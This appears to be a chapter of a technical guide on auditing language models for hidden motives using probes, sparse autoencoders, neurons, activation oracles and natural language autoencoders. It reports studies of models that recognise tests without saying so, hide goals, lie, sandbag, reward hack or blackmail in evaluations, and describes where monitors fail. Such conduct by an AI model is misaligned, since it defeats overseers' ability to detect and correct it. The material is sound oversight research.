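A bank that has no suitable real conversations can make invented ones more realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues had a copy of the audited model criticise each test message, then rewrote the message and kept the most convincing version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the rewritten test more realistic than a real conversation 26% of the time, up from 10% before rewriting, but GPT-5.5 did so only 6% of the time, up from 1%. A rate of 50% would mean that the model could not tell the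 two apart. The rewritten tests also strayed further from the question the auditor wanted to ask.

An auditor should report how realistic the tests were alongside their results, and give a clean result less weight if the model could easily tell it was being tested. A model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, and detecting this requires access to its activations.

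## Reading concepts with probes and sparse autoencoders

An auditor with access to a model's activations still has to interpret the numbers. With a *probe*, the auditor can check for something chosen in advance, such as whether the model is treating a prompt as a test. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) breaks an activation into parts with rough labels, so the auditor may notice something nobody thought to look for.

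Probes and sparse autoencoders become more useful as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's researchers now see monitoring activations as more urgent.

### A concept as a direction

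Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) both rely on the idea that a concept can be represented by a direction in a model's activation space. When the concept comes up, the activations shift in roughly that direction, whatever else the text is about.

Suppose a model's activations consisted of only two numbers. An auditor records them on texts that mention a sponsor, where they average (4, 3), and on similar texts that don't, where they average (1, −1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the vector (3, 4), which is the direction the activations move in when a sponsor comes up. Its length is 5, because 3² + 4² = 5², so dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1 in the same direction.

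To score a new activation, the auditor multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. An activation of (2, 3) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. The two averages score 4.8 with a sponsor and −0.2 without, so the halfway mark is 2.3. The new activation scores above that, so its text probably involves a sponsor. An activation of (5, −1) scores 2.2, just under the mark, so its text probably doesn't. An auditor who looked only at the first number would have concluded the opposite, because 5 is higher than the first number in the sponsor average.

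### Probes

A probe turns this score into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is the direction, and $w \cdot h$ is the multiply-and-add score. $b$ sets the cut-off, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ converts $w \cdot h + b$ to a probability between 0 and 1. With $w$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $b$ = −2.3, the activation (2, 3) gives a probability of about 0.79 and (5, −1) gives about 0.48.

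A computer adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for labelled examples that have the property and close to 0 for those that lack it. The auditor then tests the probe on examples that were not used to set $w$ and $b$.

Tatsat and Shater (2026), two quantitative analysts at Barclays, give a full account of such a probe in *Beyond the Black Box*. They studied AI agents that can either answer directly or call a tool, such as a search for market data. Their examples came from an NVIDIA dataset that records the correct next action at each step of a task. They labelled each step by whether it required a tool, then trained probes on activations from just before the agent acted.

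On OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B, the probe missed 183 of the 1,002 steps that needed a tool and raised a false alarm on 170 of the 933 that didn't, an error rate of about 18% in both cases. At these rates, most alerts would be false in a search for something rare. If a hidden motive affected 100 of a fund adviser's 10,000 recommendations, a probe with the same error rates would catch about 82 of them and raise about 1,800 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in twenty would be correct. The auditor could raise the cut-off to reduce false alarms, but would then miss more real cases.

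Labels are much harder to get for a hidden motive than for tool use. Auditors have no record of when a bank's AI adviser secretly favoured a sponsor, so they have to create examples, usually by instructing a model to favour the sponsor or by training a copy to do so. They then have to hope that an undisclosed preference in the real model produces similar internal activations.

Cheating is easier to label, because researchers can often check whether a model did a task properly. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models exploit a flaw in how a task is scored, and describes probes that detect this behaviour in real time. This is encouraging for an auditor worried about a model that games its tests, but a model can favour a sponsor without cheating.

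### When a probe learns the wrong thing

A probe uses whatever separates the two groups of examples. If every example in which the model favours a sponsor contains the phrase "partner fund", the probe may detect only the phrase. It would do very well on test cases written the same way but miss a preference for a sponsor that the documents never call a partner.

The Barclays work includes a probable example. A second probe predicted whether the agent's next action carried low, medium or high risk. Tatsat and Shater had assigned these labels by keyword. Looking something up counted as low risk, creating a file as medium, and changing a password or sending an email as high. On GPT-OSS the probe was right 90.3% of the time, but 88.8% of the test cases were low risk, so always predicting "low" would have been right almost as often. The probe identified 49 of the 69 high-risk actions.

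When the researchers tested this probe on a different set of tasks without retraining it, its agreement with the labels fell to 46.6%. In one trading episode it rated all five steps as high risk, including looking up an order and checking account details. A probe that had learned what makes an action dangerous should have rated these two steps lower. The new tasks also used different tools, and the researchers had to judge which risk level each tool belonged to, so some of the drop may come from the labels. The probe for tool use transferred much better, with 87.6% agreement.

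An auditor can check whether a probe relies on surface cues by writing test cases that separate the cue from the concept. Some should contain "partner fund" but give no reason to suspect favouritism, and others should involve a known preference that the text never mentions. The auditor can also train a simple classifier on the words of the prompt alone. If it does as well as the probe, the activations have added nothing beyond what the prompt's wording provides.

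Even an accurate probe may pick up information that the model doesn't use. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) in 16 models by pushing activations along a probe's direction. This worked no better than pushing in random directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be trained without a specific question or labelled examples. It is a small neural network that learns a dictionary of directions, called *features*, from a large number of recorded activations. It represents each activation as a mixture of only a few features.

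The first half of the network, the encoder, works out how strongly each feature is present. The second half, the decoder, uses those strengths to rebuild the activation:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f$$

As before, $h$ is the activation. The list $f$ holds one strength per feature, and ReLU replaces any negative value with zero. Each column of the table $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training looks for the values that make this loss as small as possible:

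$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the strengths multiplied by a constant $\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ gives descriptions with fewer active features but less accurate reconstructions.

In the two-number example, suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The SAE could rebuild the activation exactly from the first two directions with strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7α. It could also use the third direction alone with strength 5, for a penalty of 5α. Training favours the second option because its penalty is smaller, so the SAE describes the activation as "sponsor, strength 5" rather than as two numbers that mean little on their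 own.

Real dictionaries are far larger. Barclays used one with 16,384 features for Google's small Gemma-2B model and ones with more than 100,000 features per layer for GPT-OSS. Newer designs change how the encoder selects which features to switch on, and *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) credits them with better reconstructions and features. SAEs also work on commercial models. Anthropic trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

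### Labelling features and searching for unexpected ones

A new feature has only a number. To label it, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what those texts have in common. The public website Neuronpedia holds many labels made this way. Researchers can also strengthen the feature artificially while asking the model to define a meaningless word. *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater's first paper on the subject (2025), applies this second method to every feature in the Gemma-2B dictionary. With feature 471 strengthened, the model's definition of "X" concerned credit or financial risk.

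Labelled features let an auditor look for influences nobody has proposed. In the invented fund example, the auditor runs all 400 matched pairs through the SAE and lists the features more active in issuer A's versions. Most will reflect A's name. But suppose the list also includes a feature labelled "advertising and sponsorship". Neither the client's file nor the fund's description mentions sponsorship, so the model must have supplied the association.

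The auditor then checks whether this feature is stronger in the 80 pairs where the adviser recommended only A's version than in the 288 where the name made no difference. If all 16,384 features were tested at the 5% significance level, about 800 would pass by chance. It is therefore better to search half of the cases for candidate features and test those features on the other half. A feature that passes is grounds for strong suspicion, which the auditor must still confirm by changing the feature and checking whether the adviser's decision changes.

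Searches like this can go wrong because a label summarises the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and the feature may respond to something different at ordinary strength. Tatsat and Shater listed 15 prominent features for financial text, and one had a label about cholesterol-lowering drugs. That feature either responds to something broader than its label suggests or has no real connection with finance. In their later paper, they treat labels as aids to interpretation rather than definitive names. An auditor should read 20 or 30 texts that activate a feature, including some that activate it only moderately, before putting its label in a report.

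The dictionary may also have no feature for the motive. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* compares the number of features to a knob that sets the resolution. A small dictionary might have one feature for investment funds and none for a particular issuer. Anything the features miss stays in the reconstruction error, which the auditor cannot read.

The Barclays probes give an idea of how much information SAE features can lose. When Tatsat and Shater trained the tool-use probe on SAE features instead of raw activations, its accuracy fell from 81.8% to 75.3% on GPT-OSS and from 81.0% to 71.4% on Gemma 3 27B. The probe on raw activations was better for an auditor who needs only a yes or no, but they kept the SAE version because it let them see which features had contributed to an alert.

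The features an SAE learns also depend on its training data. An SAE trained on general web text will have learned almost nothing from a phrase that appears only in one supplier's bids, or from a loyalty that the phrase triggers. Fine-tuning can also change the model's activations, so an SAE trained on the original model may fit the bank's version poorly. An auditor can check the fit by measuring the SAE's reconstruction error on the bank's own documents. If the error is much higher than on general text, finding no suspicious feature is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden loyalty.

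### What Barclays tested

The two Barclays papers are among the few attempts to apply these methods to finance. Risk.net, a trade publication, published a version of the first in September 2026, as Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the black box*. Its experiments used small, old models:

| Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the predicted next word through the layers | GPT-2 | After a prompt about good earnings, early layers favoured "fall" and later ones "rise" |
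| Find the parts of the model that support correct answers about finance | GPT-2 Small | Parts of layers 8 and 10 contributed most |
| Predict from a news headline whether a share price will rise or fall | Gemma-2B | Features for financial terms, ticker symbols and place names were among the most useful |
| Flag biased wording in loan texts | Gemma | The system flagged three of five invented sentences |
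| Decide when an answer needs supporting documents | Gemma-2B | Low activity in two financial features triggered a search |
| Rate how positive company news is | Gemma-2B | Strengthening the credit-risk feature raised correct "very positive" ratings from 654 to 953 |

Tatsat and Shater's loan experiment sounds closest to an audit for hidden motivations, but it detects only prejudice stated in the text. They wrote some biased sentences, found the features that responded to them, and calculated what share of all feature activity these features made up in a new text. The system flagged "Loan denied due to high default rates among female entrepreneurs", which scored 0.36, but not a sentence saying that the lender had assessed income and debt, which scored 0.25. If a model refused more women but cited their debts as the reason, its text would contain nothing to flag.

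The experiment on supporting documents is also weaker than it first appears. Its one example is a question about the deadline for a type of company filing. The model gave the main deadline of four business days even without documents. Adding documents gave the answer more detail and a source, but one example can't show that low feature activity predicts mistakes.

The paper acknowledges that financial firms have not widely adopted such techniques, that analysing large models by hand is infeasible, and that finance has no benchmarks with known answers for checking an interpretation.

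The second paper, on agents, used newer models and is closer to something a bank could run. Tatsat and Shater tested the probes on recorded steps and also had GPT-OSS carry out 760 tasks. The model failed to call a tool in about a third of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged roughly three quarters of these omissions. So the activations contained a usable sign of the mistake before the model made it. The probe may simply be detecting the request, which is also present in the activations, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognised the need for a tool and ignored it.

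For tool use, the top features behind the alerts mostly had labels such as "numerical values" and "punctuation, numbers, list sequences". Questions full of figures often need a calculator or a data search, so this is a sensible cue, but it may stop working when an agent's questions change.

The researchers also removed the most important features from the probe's input in ten test cases per model. Removing ten features reversed four of the probe's ten decisions for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 reversed only one for Gemma. The test shows which features the probe depends on, but the researchers note that the model itself may not use them to decide whether to call a tool.

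Risk.net covered the bank's monitoring work in October, under the headline *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (2026). Four days later it published a podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), in which the two analysts discussed their method. If this is the system described in the paper, "go rogue" overstates what the analysts tested. The probes estimate whether a step needs a tool and how serious the next action could be. An agent placing a large trade could receive the same scores whether it was acting for its client or to benefit a sponsor.

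None of the published Barclays experiments tests for hidden motivations. A bank could adapt the method by fine-tuning an open-weight model to favour one issuer, training a probe on its activations, and testing the probe on a model with a different planted preference. The two papers show that a bank's own risk staff can do this kind of work with public models and SAEs.

### Can auditors read single neurons?

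Researchers developed SAEs because they thought a model's own parts were unreadable. A *neuron* is a single unit inside a layer. It produces one number, and the layer adds the neuron's fixed direction, multiplied by that number, to the activation. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated inputs, which made them hard to label. The best-known example, a neuron in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts than neurons and so stores several in each. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches that individual neurons are poor units to interpret.

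Research in 2026 challenged that view. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than SAE features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a grammar task (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026).

The strongest challenge to the older view came in October from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped to establish it. His paper *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative values separately. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In his account, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started with one idea and expanded from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded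 to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the 90% depends on what counts as one job and how much weight to give weak responses. The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more measurements but concentrates on one model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the model's specialised sub-networks raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. That figure comes from comparisons with random text, which are easier than comparisons between passages on similar subjects. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also accept that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

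Anthropic published supporting evidence in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model pushed the output towards the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's existing automatic label described only what activated it and didn't mention John. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still add unrelated concepts on different occasions.

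Sceptics have tested whether the result holds for other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active for each word fragment to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons because it has so many more in total. An auditor of a large model therefore has far more neurons to read, even if each one is easy to read.

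If Cammarata is right, an auditor could study the neurons already in the model and would not have to train an SAE for an open-weight model that lacks a public one. There would be no reconstruction error in which a motive could go unnoticed, and the results would not depend on the texts used to train an SAE. The auditor would still need labels for the neurons, which would carry the same risks as labels for SAE features.

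A motive might also be spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represented related concepts. Similarly, there could be no single "favour A" neuron for an auditor to find in a model that prefers issuer A.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on such examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. An auditor with good labelled examples should therefore still train a probe, while one searching without a hypothesis can try neurons first, because setting them up takes fewer resources than training a new SAE.

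The case for neurons is less certain for the closed models most banks use. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, expects at least some of Goodfire's methods to carry over but notes that nobody outside the labs knows whether those methods work on developers' secret designs. Before relying on neurons in such a model, an auditor would have to label a sample of them on the developer's premises and check how well the labels predict the neurons' activity on the bank's documents.

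## Translating activations into plain language

Probes give an auditor a score, while SAE features and neurons have labels of a few words. Two newer tools turn activations into whole sentences. An *activation oracle* answers questions about an activation, and a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question. A compliance officer can read the output of either tool, but both often produce fluent sentences that are wrong.

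### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model whose activations it would read. To use an oracle, an auditor runs the audited model on a text and records its activations. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each recorded activation, along with the auditor's question. Early in the oracle's processing, software adds the recorded activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at the matching placeholder:

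$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The fraction and the factor in front of it rescale $v$ to the same length as $h$, so the oracle can handle activations of very different sizes.

The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions in a system prompt, such as which tone they prescribed. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the largest group, about 600,000 examples, the oracles predicted the words just before or after the place in the text where the activations came from. For a model with 8 billion weights, this training took ten hours on a single high-end processor, which a bank could easily afford.

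The oracles could sometimes uncover a model's secret, even though none of their training examples involved a model with one. Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on 20 versions of a small Google model, each of which gave users hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals.

In the invented fund example, an auditor could record the activations just before the adviser's recommendation and ask the oracle, "What is the assistant taking into account?" Asking "Is the assistant recommending this fund because issuer A pays a commission?" would be riskier, because that question contains a plausible answer and the oracle, as a language model, can make up an explanation from the question alone. The oracle will often answer even when it has little evidence, because it wasn't trained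 to express uncertainty.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw both problems in oracles they built for Claude Opus 4.6. Simple rewording of a question shifted scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle to explain the model's answer to a query about bypassing electronic locks, it made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) suggests that the training data may encourage oracles to guess, because the activations often do not contain the answers to the training questions. It proposes asking instead about the next part of a model's written reasoning, because the earlier activations are more likely to contain hints of it.

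An oracle can also give a correct answer for the wrong reason. Since most of its training consists of predicting nearby words, it may recover the text around an activation and answer from that, as any reader of the transcript could. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test of this on a Qwen model, using 54 short passages that fitted both a complete maths problem and a version with a necessary fact missing. Each passage was worded identically in both versions, so its text could not show which problem the model had been given. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact.

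An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge instead of the activations. The same researchers asked an oracle whether a Chinese model was hiding information about politically sensitive subjects. On some questions, the oracle revealed more when they gave it no activations. An auditor who saw only the answers would have thought the information came from the audited model.

Other results are more favourable. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), an oracle read the activations of eight models that denied having a hidden goal. Depending on the model, it scored a lie above an honest answer 80% to 100% of the time. But when the cut-off was set to wrongly flag 2% of honest answers, it caught only 6% of the lies from a model that deliberately did badly at maths, and between 13% and 99% of the lies from each of the other seven. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of motive a model has can't tell which of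 these detection rates applies.

The copy of the model that the oracle is built from also matters. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that an oracle built from a model with a secret word rarely recovers that word. A bank that has fine-tuned an assistant should therefore build the oracle from the developer's original version if it can.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) separates describing an activation from answering questions about it, so that the question can't influence the description. One model turns the activation into text, and a separate model then answers the question from that text without seeing the activation or the original document. The text can still describe the activation incorrectly.

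### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA also describes an activation without needing a question, but it adds a way to measure how much of the activation the description captures. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the audited model. The *verbaliser* receives one activation and writes four or five short passages about it. The *reconstructor* receives only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the passages must have carried much of the original's information.

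Untrained copies can't do this, because a language model has never received one of its own mid-layer activations in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the untrained verbaliser produced nonsense, so they gave both models a *warm start*. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would need to track at each point to predict the next words. They then trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

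In the main stage of training, there are no summaries to copy. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever wording led to the closest match, while the reconstructor adjusts its own weights to get closer still. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier style, which helps keep the text readable. Training tries to make this loss small:

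$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $z$ is the verbaliser's description of it, and $AR(z)$ is the activation the reconstructor rebuilds from that description. The loss is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, averaged ($\mathbb{E}$) over many activations and descriptions.

The size of this loss means little on its own, so researchers compare it with the loss from a lazy strategy that ignores the text and always guesses the average activation, $\bar{h}$. The result is the *fraction of variance explained*:

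$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Suppose again that activations have only two numbers. The average is (2, 1), the original activation is (4, 3), and the NLA reconstructs it as (3, 2). Guessing the average gives a squared error of 2² + 2² = 8, while the NLA's reconstruction gives 1² + 1² = 2. For this activation, the fraction is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, so the description removes three quarters of the error. Perfect reconstruction would score 1, and always guessing the average would score 0.

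Anthropic's NLAs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. In theory, the verbaliser could have raised its score by writing in a code that only the reconstructor could decode. To check for this, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

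### The odd-number case again

In the odd-number test, a line of code in the prompt specified a reward for even numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. According to those descriptions, the model had noticed the reward, suspected a test of its alignment, and was still weighing odd and even answers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether this description had anything to do with the answer. They took the NLA's text at the bracket that closes the line of code, where mentions of the reward were strong, and changed "reward" to "penalty". The reconstructor turned both versions of the text into activations. Subtracting the original version's activation from the edited one gave a direction:

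$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}})$$

The researchers averaged this direction over five descriptions and added it to the model's activations at that one bracket, a technique called *steering*. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than without steering, and more often than when they steered it in a random direction. All its answers were still numbers, so the steering had not simply broken the model.

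In an earlier experiment with a rhyming poem, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the NLA's text, and the model often ended its line with "mouse" or "house". That edit might just have made mouse-related words more likely. The reward edit inserted no odd numbers, so its effect is better evidence that the description reflected something the model was using, though it is still one artificial and fragile case.

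### Measuring awareness of a test

An auditor can use an NLA to look for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't put into words. Counting a model's written remarks about being tested is an increasingly unreliable way to detect this awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified the evaluation 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

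Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations, seven that tested its alignment and nine that tested its abilities. From each transcript, they picked 50 word fragments at random from Opus's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each. Another model judged whether each description referred to a test. If any of the 50 did, the researchers counted Opus as aware of being tested in that transcript. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judging model on 97%.

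By this measure, the model was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, it never mentioned a test in writing. For comparison, the researchers applied the same method to 50 internal transcripts from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The method flagged two (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

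Nobody can observe what the model actually registered, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. They steered the model toward or away from activations associated with testing, and measured awareness rose or fell accordingly. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though some differences were small enough to be due to chance.

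These checks support comparisons between sets of transcripts. But the percentage depends on how many positions the researchers sampled, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model recognises a test or how sure it is. For example, if the method wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently of the others, it would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake with 50 descriptions per transcript, and about 39% with 500.

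The measure can also be too low. In one evaluation, a fictional company plans to replace the model, and the model has a chance to blackmail the engineer responsible. The model wrote about being tested more often than the NLA detected this awareness. Its responses were thousands of word fragments long, and the 50 positions sampled at random usually missed the relevant passage. Even the descriptions of activations right next to such a passage did not mention a test.

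Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight Qwen model to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. This gave them a known answer for each reply, which they tried to predict from activations recorded before the sign appeared. Across four sets of prompts, the best activation oracle typically ranked a marked reply above an unmarked one 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best probe reached 66%, and the best version of the *Jacobian lens*, a tool that estimates which words an activation makes more likely later on, reached 72%.

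These figures overstate how well the tools work, since each comes from the best of at least ten variants. On one set of prompts, none of the three tools clearly beat guessing. Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs. Their section sign is also an imperfect label because it tracked exam-like formats fairly well but not suspicious requests. The tools may therefore have failed partly because the label missed some kinds of awareness. Even so, an auditor shouldn't report that a model was unaware of a test just because one of these tools found nothing.

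### Why the descriptions contain inventions

NLAs often make false claims, which researchers call *confabulation*. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on a text about Korean historical records, it described the subject correctly but named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Another language model checked such claims against the source texts. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% about a named person or thing and 24% about a specific detail.

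Claims that recurred across neighbouring positions in a text were also more likely to be true than those that appeared once. For example, sponsorship deserves attention if descriptions at eight of ten neighbouring word fragments mention it, but a commission of 1.5% that appears in only one description is probably invented. The researchers also deleted claims one by one and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

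These checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. An auditor needs claims about the model's internal state, such as that it "suspects a test", which can't be verified that way. The same rules of thumb probably apply to these claims, but nobody has measured how well.

A good reconstruction score does not guarantee that a description is accurate. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. A wrong description scores as well as a right one if the reconstructor has learned which activation that description stands for. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an early example from Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation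 among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

The most worrying evidence comes from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which compares two NLAs trained on a small Qwen model. One had a normal warm start, while the other started from summaries that Claude was told to make related to the text but false. After full training, the normal NLA scored 0.70 and the other scored 0.68, although 99.3% of the second NLA's claims were implausible. Both usually identified the last word fragment correctly, which may be enough to rebuild much of the activation.

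The normal version was not much better, with only 7.6% of its claims plausible at the end of training, down from 21% after the warm start. The small model's figures probably don't apply to larger models, since the claims of Anthropic's much larger NLA were true far more often despite a lower reconstruction score of 0.61. But the experiment does show that a high score isn't evidence that a description is true. It also shows that the warm start matters, so an auditor who receives an NLA from a developer should ask how the developer wrote the summaries.

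When the same researchers ended every summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage, training removed the sentence within 100 rounds because it took up space without helping reconstruction. An irrelevant opinion in the summaries is therefore unlikely to survive training and be mistaken for the model's own.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) partly remedied confabulation by adding a short final stage of training in which a judge rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised false ones. This substantially improved accuracy, but when they used the judge throughout training, the NLA avoided errors mainly by becoming vague. Results on all their tests improved in the first 100 rounds of training, but some then got worse even as reconstruction kept improving.

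### What a true description can leave out

An accurate description of a model's activations may not explain its decision. *Would this change your answer?* gave a language model a transcript and asked it to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter the audited model's behaviour. Adding access to an activation oracle, an NLA or SAE features did not improve the predictions. The NLA's text usually mentioned both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but it stated that the detail caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

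Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they used an NLA to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improved design helped much. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, even a better translation will not reveal whether the fund adviser would have chosen differently without issuer A's name.

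These results concern behaviour whose cause was in the prompt, which an auditor can test by changing the prompt. NLAs have done better with an objective that researchers planted through training, and they can pick up information that a model doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small Qwen model to guess details such as an essay writer's native language. It guessed more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay.

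The choice of layer affects what an NLA finds. In the test with the planted objective, the objective appeared in the output of an NLA that read a layer just before the model's midpoint, while the output of one that read a layer two thirds of the way through included only particular habits that resulted from it. Bazzani and Mossing built a version that reads 28 layers at once. It roughly matched or beat the single-layer version on their tests and was better at finding secret words that showed up mainly in early layers.

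An NLA writes up to about 500 word fragments for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 fragments. Averaging the activations over a passage takes less computation. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, averaging helped to detect a made-up record that ran over several words, but it hid a secret word that was strong at only one position.

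Building an NLA requires the audited model's weights, because both halves of the NLA start as copies of that model. Using an NLA requires the model's activations. Anthropic has released trained NLAs for several popular open-weight models, so a bank that uses one of those models can start without training its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs also seem to work on fine-tuned versions of the same model, but they did not study this carefully.

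### Rules for reading the output

An auditor who uses these tools on the fund adviser can guard against most of the known errors with a few rules:

- **Decide what to read in advance.** Fix the layers, the positions and the number of descriptions per position before looking at any output, and keep everything the tool produces. Anyone who reads thousands of descriptions will find a few that sound incriminating.
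- **Describe first, then ask.** Run the NLA before the oracle. Put open questions to the oracle before specific ones, and ask about issuer B as well as issuer A.
- **Run the oracle without the evidence.** Repeat each question with no activations, and again with activations from an unrelated conversation. Also give the transcript alone to an ordinary model. If the answer stays the same, the adviser's activations have added nothing.
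- **Measure the error rate.** Check claims about the client's file and the fund documents against the originals, and report how many were false.
- **Look for repeated themes.** Ignore names, figures and quotations unless another source confirms them. If a theme recurs, check how often it also appears in descriptions of unrelated conversations, since the NLA may simply use the phrase often.
- **Compare rates.** Count mentions of sponsorship in issuer A's versions of the matched pairs and in issuer B's, using a grader who doesn't know which is which. To measure evaluation awareness, compare the test cases with replayed client conversations, using the same number of positions in each.
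- **Test the tool on a known case.** Before treating silence as good news, try the tool on a copy of the adviser with a planted preference for one issuer.
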